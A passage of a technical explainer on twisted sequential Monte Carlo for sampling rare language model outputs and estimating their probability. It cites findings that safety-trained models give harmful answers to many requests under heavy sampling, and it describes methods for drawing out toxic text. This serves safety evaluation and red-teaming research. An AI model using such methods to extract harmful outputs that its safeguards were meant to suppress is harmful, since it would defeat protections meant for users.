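# Twisted sequential Monte Carlo for sampling and estimating rare language model outputs

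## Rare outputs as a sampling problem

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo is a method for sampling text that a language model produces very rarely and for estimating the probability of that text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A fixed prompt therefore has a probability distribution over answers, and the least likely answers may include some that a developer would want to know about. Statisticians developed sequential Monte Carlo, and later its twisted variant, for other kinds of random sequences. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applied the twisted variant to language models.

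The practical question is how often a given model produces a particular kind of bad output in response to a given prompt, and what those outputs look like.

Testing a model on only a few responses per request can miss most of the requests it sometimes answers harmfully. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one response to each request by always choosing the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it wrote 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge scored the responses, and the results with 10,000 samples are sensitive to its mistakes. Even if every response were harmless, a judge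 that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would flag at least one for about 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses. Small probabilities matter when companies run these models at scale, because a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, yield one harmful answer a day on average.

Some work on rare outputs treats the prompt, rather than the output, as random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make the model deterministic, so that each prompt has exactly one answer, and estimate how often a prompt drawn from a specified distribution leads to a given token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same set-up, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Jones, Tong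 and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider randomness in both the prompt and the output. They measure the probability of a behaviour for each query, then forecast how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries rises. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, as Zhao and colleagues use it, concerns the probability over outputs for a fixed prompt. This restriction matters because Angell and colleagues found that even non-adversarial rewrites of a query can shift its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

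### What direct sampling costs

Direct sampling, the obvious approach, draws n finished outputs from the model and counts how many show the event. If the event has probability p, the count has mean np and variance np(1−p), so the relative error of the estimate is √((1−p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) for small p. An error of 10% requires np = 100, which means 10⁷ outputs for an event of probability 10⁻⁵. An error of 1% would require a hundred times as many.

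A sample of far fewer than 1/p outputs usually contains no instance of an event with probability p. For example, 10,000 outputs have a 90% chance of containing no instance of a 10⁻⁵ event. Zero hits in n draws still puts a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the probability, here 3×10⁻⁴, but doesn't show how far below that limit the probability is. As Wu and Hilton point out, a sample mean of zero cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

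Collecting bad outputs, either to read them or to train a model against them, also requires generating about 1/p outputs for each one found. Keeping only the bad outputs is a simple case of rejection sampling, and it gives exact samples of what the model does when the event occurs. Zhao and colleagues tested a small story-writing model with the opening "Once upon a time, there was a" and a classifier that had to rate the story more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of draws in this setting, which is feasible because the model is small.

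### The target distribution

Some notation makes the two halves of the question into one problem. Write s for a finished output of T tokens. The base model p0 is the language model under study, taken as a probability distribution over outputs for the fixed prompt; p0(s) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in s, each given the tokens before it. A potential φ(s) is a non-negative score of the finished output. Together they define the target distribution σ:

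σ(s) = p0(s)·φ(s) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(s)·φ(s), summed over all outputs s.

The partition function Z makes the probabilities in σ add up to one. It is also the average potential of an output drawn from the base model.

Now let φ(s) be 1 if the event occurs in s and 0 otherwise. Z is then the sum of p0(s) over the outputs that show the event, which is the event's probability under the base model. The target σ(s) is p0(s)/Z for those outputs and zero for the rest, so σ is the base model's distribution conditioned on the event. We can therefore estimate Z to learn how often the event occurs and sample from σ to see what those outputs look like.

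Evaluating p0(s)·φ(s) for one text takes just one pass through the language model and one call to the classifier. But the sum has too many terms to compute directly, about 10⁹⁴ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and outputs of only 20 tokens.

Other potentials turn other familiar tasks into the same problem. Zhao and colleagues list several, of which these are the main ones (β sets how strongly the potential counts):

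| Potential φ(s) | Task | Meaning of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if s has a property, otherwise 0 | Outputs with that property, such as passing a verifier | Probability of the property |
| Classifier's probability of class y for s, to the power β | Text of a given class, such as toxic stories or one-star reviews | For β = 1, the average probability of class y |
| exp(βr(s)) or exp(−βr(s)), with r a reward model's score | Text with high reward, as in training on human feedback, or with low reward | Average exponentiated reward |
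| Base model's probability of a given continuation after s, to the power β | Infilling: text that leads up to a known ending | For β = 1, the probability that the ending follows |

In the infilling row, the unknown text comes before the known text, and a good filler makes the known ending likely. Infilling therefore conditions on a later observation, just as sampling toxic text conditions on a classifier's later output.

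The first row is the only one in which Z is the probability of an event in the outputs themselves. When the potential is a classifier's probability, Z = 10⁻⁴ could mean that one story in 10,000 is clearly toxic, or that every story scores 10⁻⁴.

### Importance sampling

Outputs from the base model are mostly useless here, so it makes sense to draw them from some other distribution q, the proposal, under which the event is common, and then correct for having done so. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(s) gives the correction:

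Z = Σ p0(s)·φ(s) = Σ q(s) · [p0(s)·φ(s) / q(s)].

The expression in square brackets is the importance weight w(s), and the right-hand side is its average over outputs drawn from q. The mean weight of K outputs drawn from q is therefore an unbiased estimate of Z, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true value for any K. This requires only that q give nonzero probability to every output for which p0(s)·φ(s) is positive. Choosing one of the K outputs with probability proportional to its weight gives an approximate sample from σ.

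The best proposal is σ itself, because every weight then equals Z and a single draw gives Z exactly. But sampling from σ is the original problem, so real proposals only approximate it. The usual measure of the gap is the KL divergence from a distribution a to a distribution b, which is the average of log(a(s)/b(s)) over outputs s drawn from a. It generally changes when a and b are swapped. For a yes-or-no event, the divergence from σ to the base model is exactly −log Z, or about 11.5 for an event of probability 10⁻⁵. The divergence from the base model to σ is infinite, because the base model produces outputs that σ rules out.

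A toy example shows how a poor proposal fails. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, and the event follows A one time in 1,000 and B one time in 10. The event's total probability is then Z = 0.00099 + 0.001 = 0.00199, with A and B contributing about equally. Someone who has noticed that B often leads to the event builds a proposal that starts with B 99.9% of the time and otherwise follows the base model. A run of 1,000 draws will nearly always contain about a hundred instances of the event, all starting with B, and give an estimate of roughly 0.001. This is about half the true value, but nothing in the run reveals the error. In about one run in a thousand, the event also occurs after A. That sample has a weight of 990, which raises the estimate to about 0.99, some five hundred times the true value. The estimate is still correct on average over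 all runs, because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

Longer texts make this worse, because a text's weight includes a ratio of base-model to proposal probability for each token, and these ratios multiply. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the logarithm of their product has a standard deviation of 3 after 100 tokens. A text one standard deviation above the mean then has about 400 times the weight of a text one standard deviation below it, so a few samples dominate the estimate.

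### Sequential Monte Carlo

With importance sampling, we learn which samples are useful only after generating all of them. Sequential Monte Carlo applies the correction token by token and shifts computation toward more promising partial outputs during generation. For each length t, it needs an intermediate target π_t, which is a non-negative function of the first t tokens and need not sum to one. The user can choose these functions freely, except that π_0 must be 1 and the final target, π_T, must be p0(s)·φ(s). The algorithm keeps K partial outputs, called particles, and at each length does the following.

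1. **Extend.** Each particle draws its next token from the proposal q.
2. **Weight.** Each particle gets the weight w_t = π_t(first t tokens) / [π_{t−1}(first t−1 tokens) · q(new token given the earlier ones)].
3. **Average.** The algorithm records the mean of the K weights.
4. **Resample.** It draws K particles, with replacement, from the current K, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Particles with high weights tend to get several copies and those with low weights tend to disappear. After the last token this step is unnecessary, and the final weights serve to pick out approximate samples from σ.

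The estimate of Z is the product of the T recorded averages.

That product is unbiased even though the intermediate targets were arbitrary. With one particle, each intermediate π_t cancels because it appears in the numerator of the weight at step t and in the denominator of the weight at step t+1. The product reduces to π_T divided by the proposal probabilities, which is the ordinary importance weight.

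With K particles, resampling favours some particles over others, but the recorded average corrects for this exactly, so the estimate remains unbiased. In each of the K draws, particle i is copied with probability w_i divided by the sum of the weights, so on average it makes up that fraction of the next generation. The estimate also contains the recorded average, which is the sum of the weights divided by K. Multiplying the two cancels the sum and leaves w_i/K, the share that particle i would have had in plain importance sampling without resampling. Applying this from the last step back to the first shows that the expected value of the whole product is Z. Zhao and colleagues get the same result by treating the entire run, with every token and every resampling choice, as one draw from a larger space in which ordinary importance sampling applies. They also interpret each average as an estimate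 of the ratio between the partition functions of two successive intermediate targets, and these ratios multiply to Z.

The intermediate targets can be chosen freely, provided that each is nonzero for every partial text that could still lead to the event. Otherwise, the algorithm will discard some of the outputs it is meant to count.

In the toy case, suppose 1,000 particles draw their first token from the base model, and the intermediate target favours B over A by a factor of 100. About 10 particles start with B. The average weight is about 0.99×1 + 0.01×100 = 1.99, and resampling turns those 10 particles into about 500. After the second step, about 50 finished outputs show the event, whereas direct sampling would have found about two. The average weight at the second step is 0.001 in expectation, and multiplying the two averages gives the event's probability, 1.99 × 0.001 = 0.00199. The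 choice of intermediate targets doesn't bias this estimate, but it greatly affects whether a single run is useful. A target that favoured A, for example, would produce fewer instances of the event and a noisier estimate with the same mean.

### Guidance before the text ends

Suppose a classifier scores only the finished text, and nobody supplies anything better for the steps before. The natural intermediate target is then the base model's own probability of the partial text. With the base model as proposal too, every weight before the last is exactly 1 and the last is φ. The estimate is the fraction of particles that show the event, which is direct sampling again. It is actually slightly worse, because resampling among equal weights copies and drops particles at random for no gain. (Many implementations resample only when the weights have become uneven.)

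Some constraints can be checked before the text is complete. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, consider the rule that no word may have more than five letters. The simplest way to enforce it is to forbid any token that would break it. After the prompt "The Fed says", this produced fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", which satisfy the rule so far but have no natural continuation that does. Lew and colleagues instead use sequential Monte Carlo with hand-written potentials at every step. In one version, a particle's weight at each step is the total probability of the tokens that the rule still allows, so a particle stuck at "mortg" loses weight and resampling tends to remove it. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*,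 also treat constrained generation as conditioning. But a penalty based on the allowed tokens applies only after the particle has reached a bad prefix, and when the constraint is a judgment of a whole story, there may be no word-by-word rule to write down.

Particles should be weighted by the chance that the event will follow, which in the toy case is 0.001 if the first token is A and 0.1 if it is B. The idea of weighting particles by what is likely to follow comes from statistics. In *Twisted particle filters*, published in *The Annals of Statistics* in 2014, Whiteley and Lee (2012) studied particle filters, the sequential Monte Carlo algorithms used to infer the hidden state of a system from noisy observations. Their estimates are unbiased for any number of particles, but the relative variance typically grows exponentially with sequence length. Whiteley and Lee showed that essentially only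 one way of reweighting the particles' transitions brings that growth rate to zero, and that it depends on future observations. They took the word "twisting" from work on rare events, where it means reweighting the steps of a random process by a suitable non-negative function.

For a language model, the exact forecast is a sum over every possible completion, which is as infeasible to compute as the sum for Z. Stephen Zhao, Rob Brekelmans, Alireza Makhzani and Roger Grosse proposed learning an approximation to it, called a twist function, for targets whose potential is known only at the end of the text. They published the work in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024) lists it among that year's ten best papers. Because the last intermediate target is still p0(s)·φ(s), a badly trained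 twist function makes the estimate of Z less precise but does not bias it, as long as the function never assigns zero to a text that could still end in the event.

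## Defining and training the twist functions

A twist function ψ_t takes the first t tokens of an output and returns a non-negative number. The number should be high if the tokens still to come are likely to give the finished output a high potential. Zhao and colleagues use these functions to define the intermediate targets of sequential Monte Carlo. With s1:t standing for the first t tokens, the targets are

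π_t(s1:t) = p0(s1:t)·ψ_t(s1:t) for t < T, and π_T(s1:T) = p0(s1:T)·φ(s1:T).

### The optimal twist

An output can only be a sample from σ if it begins the way samples from σ begin. Its first t tokens must follow the distribution that σ implies for first t tokens, which is called the marginal σ(s1:t). To find this marginal, add up σ over every completion c, meaning every way of filling in the remaining T−t tokens:

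σ(s1:t) = p0(s1:t) · [Σ p0(c | s1:t)·φ(s1:t, c)] / Z.

The twisted target p0(s1:t)·ψ_t(s1:t) is proportional to this if ψ_t equals the sum in brackets. So the optimal twist is

ψ⋆_t(s1:t) = Σ p0(c | s1:t)·φ(s1:t, c),

the average potential of the finished text when the base model writes the rest. For a yes-or-no event, this is the probability that the event will occur, given the text so far. Before the first token it is Z.

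The optimal twist also satisfies a recursion. If x is the next token, then

ψ⋆_t(s1:t) = Σ p0(x | s1:t)·ψ⋆_{t+1}(s1:t, x), summed over the vocabulary.

In words, the forecast now is the average of the forecasts one token later. (The main text of the paper misprints the index on the right-hand side as t, but its appendix has it right.)

Multiplying ψ_t by the same constant for all partial outputs of length t has no effect on the algorithm. This multiplies every weight at step t by the constant and divides every weight at step t+1 by it, and resampling depends only on relative weights.

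### Choosing tokens with the twists

With these targets, the weight of a particle that has just drawn token x becomes

w_t = [p0(x | s1:t−1) / q(x | s1:t−1)] · [ψ_t(s1:t) / ψ_{t−1}(s1:t−1)],

where ψ_0 is 1 and φ replaces ψ_T at the last step. If the base model is the proposal, the first ratio is 1, and a token that doubles the forecast doubles the particle's weight.

But resampling can only copy tokens that some particle has already drawn. If the important first token has probability 0.01, 50 particles from the base model have about a 60% chance of missing it altogether. The twist-induced proposal therefore uses the twists to choose the tokens too:

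q(x | s1:t−1) = p0(x | s1:t−1)·ψ_t(s1:t−1, x) / Σ p0(y | s1:t−1)·ψ_t(s1:t−1, y), summed over all tokens y.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for given twists, this proposal minimises the variance of the one-step weight. It does so by making the weight the same whichever token the particle draws. When the proposal is substituted into the formula for w_t, the terms that depend on x cancel, leaving the sum in the proposal's denominator divided by ψ_{t−1}(s1:t−1). With optimal twists, the recursion makes every weight after the first equal to 1, and the first weight is Z.

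The proof applies when resampling happens after every token. An implementation that resamples less often would do better with a proposal that looks several tokens ahead, but looking even two tokens ahead with a vocabulary of 50,000 requires summing over 2.5 billion pairs.

The one-step sum takes little computation because a transformer, the usual language model architecture, scores all possible next tokens in a single pass, and a twist network can do the same. Computing the proposal therefore takes only one pass through each network.

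The last step is different because the exact proposal would need φ for every possible last token, and φ may be a separate classifier that has to be run on each finished text. With 50,000 possible tokens, that would take 50,000 classifier calls per particle. Zhao and colleagues instead train one more twist, ψ_T, to approximate φ, and use it to draw the last token. They then compute φ only for the K finished texts and multiply each final weight by φ/ψ_T to correct for the approximation.

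A variant of the previous section's toy model illustrates the effect of good and bad twists. The first token is still A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, and the event still follows B one time in 10, but it now follows A only one time in 10,000. This gives Z = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001099, of which B contributes 91%.

The optimal twists are 0.0001 for A and 0.1 for B. Multiplying them by the base model's probabilities gives 0.000099 and 0.001, so the proposal picks B 91% of the time. The first weight is the sum of the two products, 0.001099. If the second token determines whether the event occurs and its proposal uses φ itself, the second weight is the true chance of the event after the first token divided by that token's twist. This ratio is 1 for both A and B, so every run returns exactly Z, even with a single particle.

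Now suppose the twist for A is ten times too high, at 0.001. The products are 0.00099 and 0.001, the proposal picks B about 50% of the time, and the first weight is 0.00199. After B, the second weight is still 1, so a single-particle run returns 0.00199. After A, it is 0.1, so the run returns 0.000199. Each estimate is about 80% too high or too low, but the mean is still 0.4975 × 0.000199 + 0.5025 × 0.00199 = 0.001099.

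Setting the twist too low on the main route to the event is worse. If the twist for B is 0.0001, the same as for A, the proposal picks B only 1% of the time. A single-particle run then usually returns 0.0001, an eleventh of the true probability, but about once in a hundred runs it returns 0.1. As with the poor proposal in the previous section, these rare overestimates keep the mean correct.

### Contrastive twist learning

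Contrastive twist learning (CTL) is the training method that Zhao and colleagues propose. It adjusts the parameters θ of a neural network to bring the twisted targets close to the marginals of σ, by minimising

L(θ) = Σ KL( σ(s1:t) ‖ π_t(s1:t) ), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where each π_t is now rescaled to add up to one. Only two parts of each divergence depend on θ. One is minus the average of log ψ_t over partial outputs from σ, and the other is the logarithm of the sum that normalises π_t. Differentiating them and reversing the sign gives the direction in which training moves the parameters at each length:

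(average of ∇log ψ_t over σ(s1:t)) − (average of ∇log ψ_t over π_t(s1:t)).

The first term raises the twist values of partial outputs that come from the target distribution, and the second lowers the values of partial outputs that the current twisted model is likely to generate. When the twisted model's distribution matches the target, the terms cancel and training stops.

In the toy case, all twists start near 1, so the twisted model initially picks B first 1% of the time, like the base model, while target samples begin with B 91% of the time. The update raises log ψ for B in proportion to 0.91 − 0.01 and lowers it for A by the same amount. The updates stop when the twisted model also picks B 91% of the time, which happens when the twist for B is 1,000 times that for A, the correct ratio. CTL doesn't determine the twists' overall scale, so a trained twist of 0.1 doesn't necessarily mean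 a 10% chance of the event.

Both averages need samples. The samples for the second term, called negative samples, should come from the current π_t, which is hard to sample directly. Zhao and colleagues instead draw partial outputs from the base model or the twist-induced proposal and weight them by p0·ψ_t/q. They then divide each weight by the total, which introduces a bias that shrinks as the number of samples grows.

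Positive samples, for the first term, should come from σ, and there are three ways to get them.

Exact samples from the target are easy to get for some tasks. In infilling, the base model can write 25 tokens, and we then treat the last 10 as the known ending and the first 15 as the text to fill in. Those 15 tokens are an exact sample from the target for that ending, because the model generated them together with the ending.

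Rejection sampling from the base model also gives exact samples, but it needs about 1/Z draws for each one. If the potential is a classifier's probability instead of a yes-or-no event, rejection sampling keeps each output with that probability. Using a better proposal q in place of the base model would require an upper bound on p0·φ/q, which is usually unknown. Once trained, the twists can greatly reduce the compute needed for later sampling.

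If neither is practical, the algorithm runs with its current twists and uses the K finished outputs, weighted by their final weights, as approximate positive samples. Cutting these outputs off after t tokens gives positive samples for length t, so one set serves every length. The approximate positive samples may come from the same proposal as the negative ones, but their weights include the true potential of the finished text, which is how information about the event enters the training. If the event is yes-or-no and none of the K outputs shows it, the batch provides no training signal about the event.

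The KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order. The divergence from σ to π_t becomes very large if π_t gives almost no probability to sequences that are common in σ, so minimising it is called mass-covering. The reverse divergence, from π_t to σ, mostly penalises π_t for favouring sequences that are unlikely under σ. Minimising it is called mode-seeking, because π_t can settle on one kind of output and ignore others.

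In the toy case, the mass-covering divergence is 0.39 for the tenfold overestimate for A and infinite for a twist of zero. The mode-seeking divergence is 0.55 for the overestimate and only 0.09 for the zero, so minimizing it favors dropping A entirely. Every estimate would then miss the 9% of Z that comes from A, however many runs were done.

Zhao and colleagues chose the mass-covering order for a related reason. They hope that matching each length separately will keep badly trained early twists from eliminating partial outputs that would have scored well once complete. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses the same order to train a proposal for finding bad outputs, with the aim of covering as many kinds as possible.

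### Other training losses

Zhao and colleagues compare CTL with three other ways of training twists. Soft Q-learning, from reinforcement learning, uses the recursion by penalising the squared difference between log ψ_t and the log of the average of ψ_{t+1} over the next token. At the last step, it penalises the squared difference between log ψ_T and log φ. The partial outputs can come from any distribution. But only the last term contains φ, so information about finished texts reaches the early twists indirectly, through all the later ones.

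SIXO, which Lawson and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a classifier to tell partial outputs of the target from partial outputs of the base model. An ideal classifier's odds equal σ(s1:t)/p0(s1:t), the optimal twist divided by Z. SIXO draws its negative samples directly from the base model and doesn't need to weight them, whereas CTL has to approximate its negative samples. But CTL's negative samples come to resemble the target as the twists improve.

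FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains the twist to predict the outcome directly. The base model completes a partial output, and a classification loss moves ψ_t toward the potential of the result. Unlike CTL's twists, FUDGE's are meant to be actual probabilities. The completions have to come from the base model because ψ_t should match the average potential over that model's completions. So if the event follows a partial output one time in 100,000, only about one completion in 100,000 is a positive example.

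Two other methods train a proposal without learning twists. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises the KL divergence from σ to q over whole outputs, which is equivalent to maximising the probability of target samples under q. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback, minimises the reverse divergence and learns only from samples of q. Zhao and colleagues suggest DPG when exact target samples are available and CTL when positive samples are approximate.

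In the paper's experiments, DPG also learns a factor that multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities, so its proposal has the same form as a twist-induced one. But even a perfectly trained factor may be useless for resampling, which has to compare particles with different texts. DPG's factor only has to give the right relative weights to tokens that follow the same text, because doubling it for every token that could follow a particular partial output leaves the proposal unchanged.

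### The link to reinforcement learning

Training on human feedback usually rewards a model for a high score r(s) and penalises it for moving away from the base model. In symbols, it looks for the q that maximises the average of r(s) minus (1/β) times the KL divergence from q to p0. The solution is the target distribution with potential φ(s) = exp(βr(s)). For this potential, the optimal twist is

ψ⋆_t(s1:t) = exp(β·V(s1:t)), where V(s1:t) = (1/β)·log(average of exp(βr) over the base model's completions).

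V is the soft value of the partial output, which is the highest average reward, net of the penalty, that any way of continuing it could achieve. The soft value of the prompt alone is (1/β)·log Z. Taking logarithms in the twist recursion gives the soft Bellman equation, the standard rule in this branch of reinforcement learning for computing a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The twist corresponds to the critic, which evaluates the states reached so far, and the proposal corresponds to the policy, which chooses the next action.

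The order of averaging and exponentiating matters a great deal for rare outcomes. Suppose that β is 1 and that one completion in 100 has a reward of 10 while the rest have zero. The average reward is 0.1, and exponentiating it gives about 1.1. The optimal twist averages the exponentials, giving 0.99 + 0.01·e¹⁰, or about 221. Zhao and colleagues point out that controlled decoding, a method introduced by Mudgal and colleagues in 2023, learns the average reward under the base model and exponentiates it when choosing each token. It is not clear that text generated this way follows any natural target distribution.

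### Networks and their cost

Zhao and colleagues use one network for all lengths. It outputs log ψ_t, which keeps the arithmetic stable, and starts with values near zero, so that the first samples come approximately from the base model. They tried four designs:

| Design | Parts trained | Extra computation | Use in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on top of the base model | The layer | Very little | Tried, but matched the target less well |
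| Three-layer network on top of the base model | The three layers | Small compared with a pass through the base model | Stories above the 99% toxicity threshold; one-star reviews |
| Separate copy of the base model | The whole copy | About double for a forward pass, with much more memory and time for training updates | Stories weighted by their probability of being toxic |
| Separate copy with a three-layer network on top | Everything | The most of the four | Infilling |

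They generally advise against the separate copy because it does not always outperform the three-layer network. In infilling, however, the design that needed the most compute was clearly the best.

For infilling, the optimal twist is the probability of the known ending given the text so far. The network also takes the ending as an input, so a single network can serve all endings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the same approach could cover different values of β in a single training run.

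Each training run took at most nine hours on one GPU, most of it spent generating samples, but the base models were small and the texts were no longer than 20 tokens. For the 99% toxicity threshold, training consisted of 5,000 updates with batches of 1,000 ten-token outputs, or about five million outputs in total. Direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands of outputs to find one story that meets this threshold, so five million would have contained roughly 5 to 50. Training twists would hardly have been worthwhile at this level of rarity just to get a single rough estimate of the probability. It makes more sense for someone who wants many toxic samples, since the trained twists can produce them without further training.

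In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues use a variant that needs less computation. They train a proposal that is itself a language model, possibly starting as a copy of the model under study, and use importance sampling without resampling. They train the proposal with a modified parameterisation of the CTL loss, which saves computation and did best among the mass-covering losses in their preliminary experiments. Generating from the proposal still roughly doubles the computation of their overall training method, which also needs samples from the model itself.

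## Estimating the probability and checking the estimate

Once the twists are trained, a single run of sequential Monte Carlo estimates Z by averaging the particles' weights at each token and multiplying the averages. Suppose the algorithm runs with four particles on the A/B model of the previous section, with the twist for A ten times too high. The twist-induced proposal gives every particle the same first weight, 0.00199, so there is no reason to resample. If two particles begin with A and two with B, their second weights are 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 1, which average 0.55. The estimate is then 0.00199 × 0.55, or about 0.00109, and the true value is 0.001099. If three of the four begin with A, the estimate is 0.00065.

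### What an estimate proves

The estimate is never negative and averages Z over many runs, which limits how often it can be far too high. If runs returned at least a·Z with a probability above 1/a, those runs alone would lift the average above Z. The probability that a run returns at least a·Z is therefore at most 1/a, which is Markov's inequality. Setting a = 20, we can say with 95% confidence that Z is at least a run's estimate divided by 20. The divisor shrinks quickly with more independent runs. The chance that five runs all return at least a·Z is at most 1/a⁵, so the smallest of five estimates divided by 1.82 is also a 95% lower limit on Z.

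No similar bound limits how often the estimate is far too low. In the previous section's example with equal twists for A and B, a one-particle run returns 0.0001 in 99% of cases and 0.1 in the other 1%. The high value is 91 times Z, and Markov's inequality allows an estimate that high at most 1.1% of the time, so the example nearly reaches the bound. Fifty independent runs have a 60% chance of all returning the low value, in which case their perfect agreement would give no sign of the error.

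Statisticians know this failure well. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, note that an estimator that misses an important region can be consistently wrong even when its variance looks small. They add that very different algorithms have produced nearly the same values, with high confidence, that were all far from the truth.

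A high estimate is therefore evidence that the event is at least roughly that common, while a low one may only mean that the sampler missed it. This is a problem for safety claims, because a developer who wants to say that a model misbehaves less than once in a million answers needs an upper limit on Z. Direct sampling provides one, the 3/n limit for zero hits in n draws, because no output can have a weight above 1. With a learned proposal, an output that no run has drawn could have a weight in the hundreds, and usually nobody knows the maximum.

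### Bounds from both sides

Zhao and colleagues get an upper bound by running the same algorithm with one exact target sample included, which we call an anchored run here. The exact sample occupies one of the K slots, chosen at random, and its tokens are fixed in advance. The other K−1 particles draw their tokens from the proposal as usual. At each resampling step, the algorithm copies the exact sample's tokens so far into one randomly chosen slot and fills the rest by ordinary resampling, which may copy them again if their weight is high. The weights and their averages are computed as before.

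Anchoring makes a complete run, including all its tokens and resampling choices, Ẑ/Z times as likely as it is ordinarily, where Ẑ is the estimate the run gives. In the example with equal twists, ordinary runs give an estimate of 0.1 only 1% of the time, while anchored runs do so 91% of the time because 91% of exact target samples begin with B.

Taking logarithms and averaging gives the bidirectional bounds:

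average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs = log Z − KL(ordinary ‖ anchored)

average of log Ẑ over anchored runs = log Z + KL(anchored ‖ ordinary)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the ordinary average is a lower bound on log Z and the anchored average is an upper bound. Both tighten toward log Z as K grows.

With the twist for A ten times too high and one particle, a run returns 0.00199 if the text begins with B and 0.000199 if it begins with A. Ordinary runs begin with B 50% of the time and anchored runs 91% of the time. The averages give

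−7.365 ≤ log Z = −6.813 ≤ −6.427,

which places Z between 0.00063 and 0.00162. The gaps are 0.55 and 0.39, the two divergences that the previous section gave for this proposal. With four particles and no resampling, the bounds narrow to −6.927 and −6.722, or 0.00098 and 0.00120. With equal twists and one particle they are −9.14 and −2.92, a factor of 500 apart. The error that fifty ordinary runs could hide is now obvious.

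Anchored runs also provide the missing upper confidence limit on Z. The average of 1/Ẑ over anchored runs is at most 1/Z, so by Markov's inequality, the chance that Ẑ is below Z/a is at most 1/a. One anchored run with a fresh exact sample therefore gives 95% confidence that Z is at most 20 times the run's estimate.

The gaps also bound the error of the samples. Suppose we keep only one finished text from a run, chosen according to the final weights. Discarding the rest of the run cannot increase a KL divergence, so the KL divergence between that text's distribution and σ, in each direction, is at most the corresponding gap. The sampler is therefore nearly exact if the bounds nearly meet, but the retained text may still be good if they are far apart, because the gaps are only upper limits.

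The bounds hold for averages, and a small set of exact samples can miss part of the target. If the twist for A is zero, every ordinary run returns 0.001. Twenty exact samples have a 15% chance of all beginning with B, and if they do, the anchored runs also return 0.001. The bounds then seem to meet at 0.001, which is 9% too low, although the true upper bound is infinite.

### Where the exact samples come from

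The upper bound needs an exact target sample, which is hardest to get when the event is rarest. Getting twenty exact samples by rejection sampling would take about 20/Z draws, and counting the hits among those draws already estimates Z with a relative error of about 22%. For a yes-or-no event, the upper bound therefore usually becomes available only after direct sampling has given a usable estimate of Z. A bad answer found by searching cannot replace an exact sample, because the search may favour kinds of bad answer that the model seldom gives.

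Simulating data is an easy way to get an exact sample when the target depends on an observation that the model can generate. Grosse and colleagues introduced this trick for statistical models. They draw the hidden quantities first and then data that depend on them, which makes the hidden quantities an exact sample given those data. The exact infilling samples in the previous section come from the same trick. But it gives no exact sample when a user supplies the ending, and Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds on real data. The trick also doesn't help with a rare event, because the event almost never occurs in the simulated data, and repeating the simulation until it does is rejection sampling.

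Grosse and colleagues suggest measuring an estimator's accuracy on simulated data that resemble the real data, which gives a rough indication of its accuracy on the real data but no guarantee. For rare outputs, one could similarly check the sampler on a more common version of the event, such as text exceeding a lower toxicity threshold, but one would have to assume that its accuracy carries over to the rarer version.

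### The 2024 experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested this on models that were small by 2024 standards. For the toxicity threshold, they used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, and had it generate ten tokens. A story counted as toxic if the classifier's non-toxic score was −5 or lower, which corresponds to the 99% threshold above. They compared the two bounds as the number of samples grew, using 20 runs per point and a randomly chosen exact sample for each upper-bound run.

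With the base model as proposal and no resampling, the runs generally produced no toxic stories. The lower bound was then near −36, which reflects only the 10⁻¹⁶ added to the potential to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With resampling based on the learned twists, the bounds for this proposal eventually met, but only with many particles. The twist-induced proposal gave tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer samples.

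Once the twists were in the proposal, resampling made no difference. Good twists make the weights nearly equal, which leaves resampling little to correct, and errors have little room to build up over ten tokens. In this test, the gain over the base model therefore came from the learned proposal, and plain importance sampling was enough to achieve it.

The bounds have a second use, which is to grade any sampler whose probabilities can be computed, including a fine-tuned model. The two divergences between a proposal q and the target are

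KL(q ‖ σ) = average over q of log[q(s) / (p0(s)·φ(s))] + log Z

KL(σ ‖ q) = average over σ of log[p0(s)·φ(s) / q(s)] − log Z

and only log Z is hard to compute, provided that samples from σ are available. Zhao and colleagues compared six training methods in this way on three tasks: 20-token stories weighted by their probability of being toxic, ten-token continuations of "I bought this" by GPT2-Medium weighted by the probability of a one-star review, and 15 tokens of infilling before a known ten-token ending. The scores are for single draws from each proposal, without resampling, and lower is better.

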